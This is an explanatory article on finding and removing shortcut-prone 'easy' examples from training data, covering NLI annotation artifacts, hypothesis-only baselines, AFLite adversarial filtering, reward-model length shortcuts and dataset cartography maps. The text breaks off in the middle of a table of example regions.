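# Removing Easy Examples from Training Data: Adversarial Filtering and Dataset Cartography

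## Shortcuts in training data and the idea of removing easy examples

Classification models learn from labelled examples, such as photographs each tagged with the name of an animal. Some datasets contain shortcuts, which are features that predict the label but are not part of the task. If cows stand on grass in most of the photographs, a model can learn to identify cows by the grass, and it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

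Adversarial filtering and dataset cartography are two ways to find examples that models can solve with shortcuts, so that researchers can leave those examples out of training. Adversarial filtering means choosing or replacing examples so that a given model can no longer predict their labels well. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a version that needs little computation and repeatedly deletes the examples that simple classifiers most often predict correctly. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) instead sorts examples by how a model's predictions for them change during training. Much of the evidence on both methods comes from one task, natural language inference.

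### Natural language inference and the hypothesis-only baseline

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. The best-known dataset is the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs. Because every worker had to write all three kinds, the labels are nearly equally common, and a random guess is right about 33% of the time.

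*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A crowd worker wrote a hypothesis for each label. The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one adds a purpose, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." All three labels are correct, but someone who had never seen the premise could make a good guess at them, because vague counts tend to go with entailment, purposes with neutral and negations with contradiction.

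This happens because people who write hundreds of sentences for small payments fall back on a few tricks. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses often use generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", that neutral ones add adjectives and reasons, and that contradictions use "nobody" and "no", or say that the people in the caption are sleeping. Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer, probably because workers often made an entailment by cutting words out of the premise. Some of the tricks may come from the instructions, which used a picture of two running dogs and gave "there are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment, "some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence, and "the pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction. NLI researchers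 call these patterns annotation artifacts. Nobody can spot them by checking examples one at a time, because each example is fine on its own and the pattern exists only across the dataset.

To measure how well the artifacts predict the label, researchers train a model on the hypotheses alone. This hypothesis-only baseline is the standard example of a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of the input. The model can't perform the inference without the premise, so any accuracy above chance must come from regularities in the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier over words and word pairs and got 67.0% on SNLI, against 34.3% for always naming the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently reached 69.0% with a small neural network. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues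 (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, got 72.0% with RoBERTa, a much stronger language model. RoBERTa scored 92.6% when given both sentences, so the premise added only about 20 points.

That alone does not prove that a model trained on full pairs ignores the premise, since it could get the same 72% right by using the premise. To get more direct evidence, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and examples it got wrong ("Hard"). The best of three NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. The gap suggests that the model relied partly on cues in the hypothesis alone, though some Hard examples may be difficult for other reasons.

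Other datasets have the problem to varying degrees. Poliak and colleagues ran their baseline on ten datasets and beat the majority label on six. The largest relative gains came on datasets where people had been asked to write the hypotheses, such as SNLI and its more varied successor MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, the baseline scored about 55%, against 35% for the majority label. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the models' hypotheses, against 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

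A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset has shortcuts, but a low score does not rule them out. Dataset builders still rely on low scores. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset on Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected by chance, as a sign that it is robust against simple artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) gives a counterexample in which each premise contains one code word and each hypothesis contains another. Neither word alone determines the label, but the two together do. Every partial-input baseline therefore scores at chance, while a model with the full input can label every example correctly without understanding the text. Real data has milder versions of this problem. The paper's hypothesis-only model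 scored 70.1% on SNLI, and adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously failed. In one case, the model answered correctly from "camera" and "The young boy is crying", a combination from which a person could infer little.

### Two kinds of test set, and a control for size

Testing doesn't reveal a shortcut when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset for training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. New images from the same generator keep this arrangement, so a network that has learned only the positions classifies them all correctly. When the positions change, it does no better than guessing.

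Test data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it was collected independently. For SNLI, the official test set is in-distribution, and a common out-of-distribution test is HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). HANS tests whether models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words, a shortcut that no hypothesis-only model could use. This rule usually holds in the MultiNLI training data, where McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit it and 261 that break it. HANS contains many that break it, such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Four models with high scores on MultiNLI's own test set, including BERT, mostly got less than 10% of these right, when chance accuracy is 50%, because they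 answered "entailment" nearly every time.

Out-of-distribution tests may contain biases of their own, as Le Bras and colleagues note, and the examples in HANS are generated from templates. A gain on one test shows that a model relies less on the particular shortcut that fails on that test. Any broader claim requires gains on several tests.

Filtering also makes a dataset smaller, which by itself changes a model's accuracy. To control for this, researchers can train a second model on a random subset of the same size as the filtered one. Any difference between the two models is then due to which examples the filter kept. The effect of size depends on the test. When Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a random 92,000 of SNLI's 550,000 training examples, in-distribution accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 88.3%. On the word-overlap part of HANS, a random subset of 182,000 examples lowered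 accuracy from 88.4% to 56.6%, with large swings between training runs. Without the random-subset control, comparing a filtered model with the full one on that test would give a badly misleading picture of the filter's effect.

### The case for filtering, in three claims

Researchers do not know every shortcut, so they cannot write rules to remove or balance each one. The filtering methods instead use a model to find the easy examples. AFLite uses a pretrained encoder, a network such as BERT or RoBERTa that has learned from a large body of text by filling in masked words. The encoder turns each example into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts that the network treats alike get similar embeddings. A simple classifier can then learn which patterns in those numbers predict the label, including patterns that researchers have not identified.

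The reasoning that leads from there to a better model has three steps, and each is an empirical claim that could fail while the others hold:

1. The examples that a model can solve by a shortcut are the ones that it finds easy.
2. A model that trains without them has to learn the task, because the shortcut no longer works.
3. The examples that remain are enough to learn the task from.

Researchers can check whether the easy examples are the ones with shortcuts by reading the deleted examples, or by running a partial-input baseline before and after filtering. They can test whether the filtered model has learned the task rather than the shortcuts by comparing it, on out-of-distribution data, with a control model trained on a random subset. They can check whether enough data remains by comparing the filtered model with one trained on the full dataset.

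Gururangan and colleagues raised several doubts about removing easy examples in 2018, before AFLite existed. An example can be easy because it is simple. The word "animal" is a giveaway for entailment, but a dog is an animal, and a model that is never trained on such pairs may not learn that. Le Bras and colleagues concede that their method, AFLite, might discard genuinely easy examples along with the spurious ones.

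Deletion can also create new shortcuts, as Gururangan and colleagues argue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 hypotheses contain the word "no", of which 800 are contradictions and the rest are split evenly between the other labels. The rule "no means contradiction" is right 80% of the time. If a filter removes those 800 examples, "no" never occurs with a contradiction, and a model can rule out that label whenever the word appears. A procedure that searches again after every deletion, as AFLite does, may catch the new shortcut, but only if its own classifiers can detect it. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected the answers to defeat a group of weaker classifiers, several of which read only part of the input. BERT, a stronger model that read the whole input, solved the dataset easily.

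SNLI is large enough that a model can learn from much less of it. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained on a random third, in-distribution accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. On WinoGrande, a much smaller set of about 40,000 pronoun puzzles, training on a random third lowered accuracy by more than six points. Which examples remain also matters, because the same researchers found that a model could fail to learn when trained with no easy examples.

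There are also alternatives to deleting easy examples outright. Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance the give-away features across the labels, since the problem is how often those features appear with each label, not any single example. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) keeps every example but gives less weight to those that a hypothesis-only model already predicts confidently.

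### Preference pairs and reward models

Developers of chat assistants use another form of labelled data, the preference pair. This is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, by a person or by another AI model. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score any response, and the developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

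The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the canonical basis for reward models:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(reward gap), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs, so those three gaps give losses of 0.69, 0.13 and 2.13. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding ten points to every score would change nothing, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward as an absolute measurement.

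The formula contains no term for the reason behind a preference, so a reward model can learn a shortcut. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives an example in which the chosen answer is more cautious, and the rejected answer is shorter and leaves out a critical caveat. The caveat is a good reason to prefer the first answer, but a model that has only the two texts and the preference label could equally learn that longer is better. If length and preference are correlated across the dataset, learning this lowers the loss. Suppose the two responses differ in length by the same amount in every pair, and the longer one is chosen in 70% of pairs. A reward model that scored only length would do best by scoring the longer response 0.85 higher. Its average loss would fall from 0.69, the value for pure guessing, to 0.61, even though it had learned nothing about the content.

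The loss already gives more weight to difficult pairs. Each pair's influence on the model is weighted by 1 − σ(reward gap), so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no further influence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining. This weighting gives little protection against shortcuts, because a pair loses its weight only after the model has learned to rank it, and the model may have learned to do so by using length.

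The three claims also apply to preference pairs, but a longer response is sometimes better because it is longer. The extra sentence may be a caveat that the shorter response needed. A filter that removed every pair in which the longer response won would also remove such pairs, which are evidence that caveats matter.

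## How AFLite finds and removes predictable examples

AFLite grew out of an earlier method that swapped examples instead of deleting them. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a test of common sense from video captions. A model reads one caption and the start of the next, then picks the right ending from four. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one wrong ending is "smiles with someone as the music plays".

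The right endings mostly come from the real captions. A language model wrote the wrong ones, because people who write wrong answers leave artifacts like those in SNLI. But machine-written sentences also have a distinctive style, which a classifier can learn to spot without understanding what the sentences describe.

To counter this, Zellers and colleagues produced far more wrong endings than they needed and searched for ones that a classifier could not tell from real endings. The language model wrote 1,023 endings for each context, and nine at a time served as the wrong answers. In each round, the researchers split the questions at random, trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and ran it on the other 20%. A wrong ending counted as easy if the classifier scored the real ending higher. The procedure then replaced two easy endings per question with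 endings from the pool that the classifier scored higher, and started again with a new split.

The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending, its choice of words and the order of its most common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the results to catch machine-written endings that were as good as the real one. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered less than 60% correctly.

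BERT reached 86% soon afterwards. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman et al., 2019) investigated how. BERT scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, where chance is 25%. With the context included, shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. With shuffled words and no context, it scored 60.4%. Most of its success therefore came from recognising the style of the machine-written endings, which the four small models could not do.

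To fix the problem, the researchers filtered again with BERT-Large as the classifier, retraining it from the pretrained network in every round. On endings from SWAG's language model, its accuracy leveled off at about 75%, because too few of them could fool it. On endings from GPT, a stronger language model, its accuracy dropped below 30%. This kind of filtering therefore needs both a strong classifier and a strong source of replacements. The finished dataset, HellaSwag, has 70,000 questions, on which people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%.

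### From replacing answers to deleting examples

The SWAG method works only where a machine can produce spare wrong answers, and it requires a lot of computation when the classifier is as large as BERT. Sakaguchi and colleagues designed AFLite to avoid both problems. Their dataset, WinoGrande, consists of sentences with a blank and two candidate words to fill it. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in pairs, or twins, that are nearly identical but have opposite answers. There was no pool of replacements, so AFLite only deletes examples. It computes an embedding of every example once, then trains small linear classifiers on those embeddings in each round instead of retraining a large model.

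After checks by other crowd workers, WinoGrande had 53,000 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of them, which they then discarded, and used the model to compute embeddings for the other 47,000. In each round, they trained 64 logistic regressions on these embeddings, each on a random 10,000 questions, and deleted up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers most often got right. At the end, 12,282 questions were left. Deleting the rest at 500 per round would take about 70 rounds.

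One pair of twin sentences that AFLite flagged is about a monkey who enjoyed playing with balls but ignored blocks, because he found them exciting in one version and dull in the other. "Them" refers to the balls in the first version and the blocks in the second, so a model can get both right by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey likes. A filter that counts how often each word occurs with each answer would have trouble finding this pattern, because no single word predicts the answer. It is less clear that the pattern is a shortcut, since someone who reasons that monkeys play with what excites them uses much the same connection.

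Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the effect by reducing each embedding to one number and comparing its distribution for the two answer options. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random deletion, 2.42 after filtering by word counts and 0.12 after AFLite. This is strong evidence that AFLite worked as designed, but weaker evidence about shortcuts in general, because the measurement uses the same RoBERTa embeddings as the filter. The deletions also partly damaged the dataset's design, because AFLite can remove one twin and leave the other. About a third of the remaining questions have no twin.

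### The objective and why nobody can compute it

*WINOGRANDE* gives the algorithm with little justification. Le Bras and colleagues later derived it from an explicit goal. Let D be the dataset and S a subset of it. Fix an embedding and a type of classifier, such as logistic regression. Split S at random into a training part and a held-out part T, train the classifier on the first and test it on T. The average accuracy over all such splits is what they call the representation bias of S, written here as R(S). The goal is:

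minimise R(S) over all subsets S of D that contain at least n examples

The aim is to find a subset of at least n examples where training on some of them, using these embeddings, helps as little as possible in predicting the others. Without this minimum, the best subset could be a handful of examples, too few for any model to learn anything from.

The exact solution cannot be computed in practice. Even for a single S, the average covers too many possible splits to enumerate, and the search has to cover every candidate subset. SNLI provides roughly 495,000 examples here, and a dataset of that size has 2^495,000 subsets, a number with about 149,000 digits.

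Le Bras and colleagues deal with the average by rearranging it. Write c(i, T) = 1 if the classifier trained without T predicts the label of example i correctly, and 0 if it does not. Then:

R(S) = average over T of [ (1/|T|) × sum of c(i, T) over the examples i in T ]

This adds up the examples within each split, and then averages over splits. The same total comes out if one takes each example in turn and averages over the splits that hold it out. If all held-out sets have the same size and are equally likely, every example is held out equally often, and the formula becomes:

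R(S) = (1/|S|) × sum of p(i) over the examples i in S

The predictability score p(i) is the probability that a classifier trained without example i predicts that example's label correctly. (Le Bras and colleagues include a factor of 1/|S| in the score when they derive it, but their algorithm uses the plain share of correct predictions.) The representation bias is the average predictability score. Training a few dozen classifiers on random splits gives an estimate of the scores.

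Suppose four examples have scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average is 0.7, and deleting the first example would lower it to 0.6 if the other scores stayed the same. In practice the other scores change, because the classifiers no longer train on the deleted example. If it was one of many examples from which they learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction, the others become slightly harder to predict. Each score therefore depends on which other examples are in the subset, so finding the best subset would still mean searching through all possible subsets.

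AFLite approximates the best possible subset. It deletes the examples with the highest scores, recomputes the scores on what is left, and repeats. Le Bras and colleagues describe three versions of this procedure. The most careful deletes one example at a time. Another picks examples to delete at random, favoring those with higher scores. AFLite deletes a group of top-scoring examples at once, which takes much less computation. Le Bras and colleagues leave an experimental comparison of the three to future work, so it's unknown how close AFLite comes to the best subset.

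### The algorithm on SNLI

For their strictest version of SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used 64 partitions (m = 64), 50,000 training examples per classifier (t = 50K), slices of 10,000 (k = 10K) and a threshold of 0.75 (τ = 0.75). Readers who compare the two papers should note that *WINOGRANDE* uses n for the number of classifiers and m for the size of their training sets. With the SNLI settings, the procedure is:

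1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the 550,000 training examples. This is the warm-up model. Use it to compute an embedding for each of the other 495,000 examples, taken from the last layer before the output. Discard the 10%, because the network has already seen those labels.
2. Choose 50,000 of the remaining examples at random and train a linear classifier on their embeddings. Let it predict the labels of all the others, and record whether each prediction is correct.
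3. Repeat step 2 until there are 64 classifiers, each with a new random choice of training examples.
4. Give every example its predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of all predictions for it.
5. Among the examples with a score of at least 0.75, delete the 10,000 with the highest scores. If fewer than 10,000 reach 0.75, delete those and stop.
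6. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop as well if the dataset has shrunk to the target size n.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so it takes little time to train. The network that produces the embeddings takes much more computation, but it runs only once, at the start. Each example is scored only by classifiers that were not trained on it, so a high score means that training on other examples was enough to predict its label.

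These settings imply that in the first round, each classifier trains on 50,000 of the 495,000 examples and predicts the other 445,000, or 90%. An average example therefore receives about 57 predictions from the 64 classifiers, and at least 43 must be correct for its score to pass the threshold. If 55 are correct, its score is 0.96, which is above the threshold. If 40 are correct, its score is 0.70, and it can't be removed in this round.

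Passing the threshold only makes an example a candidate for deletion. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a variant of AFLite on the validation sets of SNLI and three other datasets, with no limit on how many examples a round could remove. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of them. If the training examples behave similarly, hundreds of thousands score above 0.75 at the start, but the first round can remove only 10,000. An example with 55 correct predictions would probably have to wait for a later round, since thousands of others would have a perfect score. Meanwhile, its score may fall as similar examples are removed.

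Le Bras and colleagues ended up with 92,000 examples. Going from 495,000 to 92,000 in slices of 10,000 takes 40 full rounds and a final one that deletes about 3,000. That adds up to some 2,600 linear classifiers but only one fine-tuned RoBERTa. The conditions change along the way:

| Round | Examples at the start | Predicted by each classifier | Predictions per example | Correct predictions needed to reach 0.75 |
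|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495,000 | 445,000 | about 57 | 43 |
| 21 | 295,000 | 245,000 | about 53 | 40 |
| 41 | 95,000 | 45,000 | about 30 | 23 |

By the last round, each classifier trains on more than half of the data, and each score is based on only about 30 predictions. One more correct prediction then raises a score by about three points, compared with less than two at the start. So the choice between two borderline examples depends more on chance towards the end, which is also when the examples closest to the threshold are filtered.

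Some of the examples that AFLite removed from SNLI have the artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues had described. One pairs a premise about a woman preparing to run on a treadmill with the contradiction "A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill." In another, the neutral hypothesis adds that three young men are watching tennis "because their brother is playing". Other removed examples are simple, such as the entailment "A man smiles" from a premise in which a man smiles behind a food stand. One example that AFLite kept requires inferring that people throwing tomatoes at each other are having a food fight. The researchers picked these few examples, so they can't show how common each kind is. AFLite does nothing to keep the labels balanced, and Le Bras and colleagues note that the filtered dataset has many more neutral examples than contradictions.

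### A test with a planted shortcut

Nobody knows exactly which SNLI examples contain shortcuts, so Le Bras and colleagues also tested AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted a shortcut. The data consists of points in a plane from two classes, arranged in concentric circles. A linear classifier can't separate a ring from what lies inside it, because its boundary in a plane is a straight line. A support vector machine (SVM) with a radial kernel can have a closed curve as its boundary, so it can learn the real rule.

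The researchers then gave the points extra features. For 75% of the points in each class, these features followed a distribution specific to the class, so a linear classifier could use them to predict the class. For the other 25%, the features were noise. They made four such datasets, each with a different separation between the two classes. They ran AFLite with 128 classifiers per round, each trained on 100 points, and deleted one point at a time.

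On the dataset with the widest separation (0.8), which also had some labels flipped, logistic regression scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% after it, about what guessing would give with two classes. The SVM fell from 97.0% to 90.7%. On the dataset with the narrowest separation (0.4), logistic regression fell from 75.4% to 53.4% and the SVM from 83.8% to 70.7%. Filtering had removed most of what the linear model relied on but left the real rule in the data for a model that could learn it.

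The SVM's drops of 6 and 13 points are harder to interpret. The SVM may also have used the planted features, or it may have done worse because it had fewer examples to learn from. A random-subset control would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the reported results compare only the full and filtered data.

The setup is also as favourable to AFLite as it could be, because the filter's linear classifiers could easily learn the shortcut but could not learn the real task. A high predictability score could therefore come only from the shortcut or from luck. This does not hold for language data. The warm-up model has learned to arrange its embeddings so that its output layer can predict the labels from them. If RoBERTa solves an example by comparing the premise with the hypothesis, as it should, the embedding also contains the result of that comparison, and a linear classifier can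 use it. The example then gets a high score, and AFLite is as likely to remove it as one that RoBERTa solves by using the word "sleeping".

### One pass or many

A much simpler filter would train one model and delete, in a single step, the examples it predicts most reliably. Le Bras and colleagues tried this on SNLI, keeping as many examples as AFLite had. RoBERTa's score fell from 92.6% on the original dataset to 72.1% with the simple filter and 62.6% with AFLite. The simple filter achieved most of the reduction but left predictable examples that AFLite removed.

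The simple filter uses one model instead of 64 and one pass instead of about 40, so this comparison can't show how much each difference contributes. A different filter provides better evidence on the value of repeated scoring. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) cleaned TruthfulQA, a benchmark that asks models to choose between a true answer and a common misconception. They found that a classifier could often pick the true answer from six surface features, such as its length and number of negations, without seeing the question. Their filter, Audit-Prune, deletes the question whose two answers differ most in the direction the classifier exploits, then refits the classifier before the next deletion.

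Namjoo and colleagues measured the remaining shortcut by the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier has learned nothing. TruthfulQA started at 0.715. When they scored all 790 questions once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. When they rescored the remaining questions after each deletion, it reached 0.51 with 401 questions left. Once a filter has removed the questions with the strongest cue, that cue may no longer matter, but deleting by the old ranking still removes questions because of it and leaves other cues in place. Audit-Prune is not AFLite, but the same reasoning applies to any filter that ranks examples by what a classifier has learned from the full dataset.

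### How the result depends on the embedding, the classifier and the threshold

AFLite deletes the examples that a particular kind of classifier can predict from a particular embedding, without defining what counts as a shortcut, so different choices produce different datasets. Le Bras and colleagues ran it on SNLI with three embeddings. Embeddings from an older model based on GloVe word vectors left 138,000 examples, BERT left 109,000, and RoBERTa left 92,000. The RoBERTa subset was also the hardest for nearly every full-input model they tested. The weaker embeddings were still partly effective, since RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 13.7 points on the GloVe subset.

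Phang and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale, with embeddings from 18 different models and four datasets. Filtering with stronger models generally left harder subsets. On MultiNLI, most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full validation set, but none scored above 45% on the examples that remained after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Filtering particularly hurt the accuracy of models related to the one that supplied the embedding. In a ranking of all 18 by accuracy, almost every model fell several places on the subset that its own pretrained network had helped to select, and none rose.

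That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the filtered data as a benchmark. Part of what AFLite removes must be specific to the network that produces the embeddings, because if it removed only shortcuts that all models share, the choice of embedding would matter little and no model would be singled out. In *HellaSwag*, by contrast, BERT-Large served as the filter and still outperformed every other model. But *HellaSwag* used a different procedure, which gave the questions new wrong answers, and most of the other models tested were much weaker.

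A strong embedding doesn't guarantee that AFLite will find a given shortcut either. Namjoo and colleagues also ran AFLite on TruthfulQA, with 64 logistic regressions on embeddings from a model called BGE-large, and compared it with Audit-Prune and random deletion, keeping 476 of the 790 questions in each case. The six surface features still separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.603 after AFLite, compared with 0.528 after Audit-Prune and 0.715 after random deletion. AFLite removed about half of the shortcut without being given the six features, and its other deletions were questions that were easy for other reasons. Audit-Prune had an advantage because it optimises the same six features that the test measures. AFLite is meant for shortcuts that researchers don't know about, and when they do know which shortcut they want to remove, targeting it directly works better.

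The choice of classifier also limits AFLite. A linear classifier misses shortcuts that are in the embedding but need a more complicated rule to detect, so they stay in the dataset. A more powerful classifier would catch more of them, but it would also come closer to solving the real task, and the filter would start to delete good examples. In the circles experiment, a filter built on the SVM could have predicted the labels of most points from their position alone. SWAG's creators faced the same choice and deliberately used models that saw only style, which protected the questions that require common sense but left in the cues that BERT picked up.

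The threshold and the target size decide when AFLite stops. Le Bras and colleagues let the threshold of 0.75 end the filtering, which left 92,000 SNLI examples. For their tests on out-of-distribution data, they instead set a target of 182,000 to give the final model more training data. At the same slice size, AFLite reaches that target after about 31 rounds. Results for "SNLI filtered with AFLite" can therefore refer to either dataset, and the larger one keeps many examples that the stricter version deletes.

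The same threshold is also stricter on some tasks than on others. WinoGrande has two possible answers, so a classifier that guesses is right half the time, and 0.75 is halfway between guessing and always being right. On SNLI, guessing is right only a third of the time, so the classifiers must beat chance by a wider margin before an example is deleted. On both tasks, an example that the classifiers nearly always get wrong has a score close to zero and stays in the dataset, whether it is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

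## How training-dynamics maps sort examples

Dataset cartography uses two numbers that are meant to separate difficult, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, which AFLite's single score doesn't separate. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a whole dataset for five or six epochs (passes through the data). At the end of each epoch, they recorded the probability the model gave to each training example's label. The changes in these probabilities are the model's training dynamics, and the two numbers are the average and the spread of each example's probabilities across epochs.

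### Confidence, variability and correctness

Write p(e) for the probability that the model gives to an example's label after epoch e, and E for the number of epochs. Then:

confidence = (1/E) × sum of p(e) over all epochs

variability = square root of [ (1/E) × sum of (p(e) − confidence)² over all epochs ]

Confidence is the mean probability the model assigns to an example's dataset label across epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of those probabilities. Both measures use the dataset label even if it is wrong, so confidence is low when the model assigns high probability to a different answer. Swayamdipta and colleagues also use a coarser measure, correctness, which is the share of epochs in which the model's top answer matches the label.

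Here are three invented examples from a task with two possible answers:

| Example | Probability of the label after epochs 1 to 6 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 0.20, 0.85, 0.35, 0.90, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 3 of 6 |
| C | 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.08, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 of 6 |

B's six probabilities add up to 3.65, so their mean is 0.61. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.09, and the square root of that is 0.30. A and C have the same variability, so only confidence separates an example the model always gets right from one it always gets wrong.

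Variability does not depend on the order of the probabilities. If B's probabilities had been 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, all three measures would be the same, although the model would have learned the example steadily instead of going back and forth. High variability can therefore mean that the model's probabilities fluctuated throughout training or that it learned the example late.

### Why the points form a bell

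A data map plots variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical, and colour usually shows correctness. On the maps by Swayamdipta and colleagues, the points form a bell on its side, with the widest spread of confidence on the left and a bulge on the right. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, call the same shape an inverted C.

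Much of this shape follows from arithmetic. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself. The average of the squares is therefore at most the confidence. The square of the variability equals the average of the squares minus the square of the confidence, so:

variability² ≤ confidence − confidence² = confidence × (1 − confidence)

Variability cannot exceed the square root of confidence × (1 − confidence). Example A has a confidence of 0.97, so its variability can be at most 0.17. The limit is highest at a confidence of 0.5, where it is also 0.5. An example reaches this maximum only if the model gives its label a probability of 0 in half of the epochs and 1 in the other half. On the map, the limit forms a half circle, so the top right and bottom right corners are empty for every dataset and model.

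The limit does not explain the gap in the inverted C, at the middle of the left edge, because an example whose label has a probability of 0.5 after every epoch would sit there, with a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0. The number of examples near that point depends on the data and the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues found fewer such examples in QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, than in their other three datasets. When they mapped SNLI with weaker models, such as one that ignores word order, the shape was less curved and the regions were less distinct. They suggest that these models were too weak to overfit the data.

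The shape of a map also depends on how the researcher defines the probability. Lago and colleagues mapped a dataset of tweets that can each express several emotions. They averaged the probabilities of each tweet's correct labels before computing confidence and variability, which smoothed out the fluctuations and made the inverted C disappear. The shape of a map is therefore weak evidence that a dataset contains three natural kinds of example.

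### The three regions

Swayamdipta and colleagues named three parts of the map. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, like A. Ambiguous examples have high variability, like B. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, like C. These are real examples from their maps:

| Region | SNLI | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-learn | "A girl sits with excavating tools examining a rock" and "Two men writing a draft of a speech". Label: contradiction | A man buys roses instead of carnations because one of the two "were more beautiful". Label: roses |
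| Ambiguous | A smiling woman in a blue apron stands by a pile of bags, and "The woman is wearing a red dress". Label: neutral | A dog runs towards Leslie and away from Lawrence because one of them has soap for its bath. Label: Lawrence |
| Hard-to-learn | "Photographers take pictures of a girl sitting in a street" and "The photographer is taking a picture of a boy". Label: entailment | Jason, unlike Joel, got into financial trouble because one of them managed his money badly. Label: Joel |

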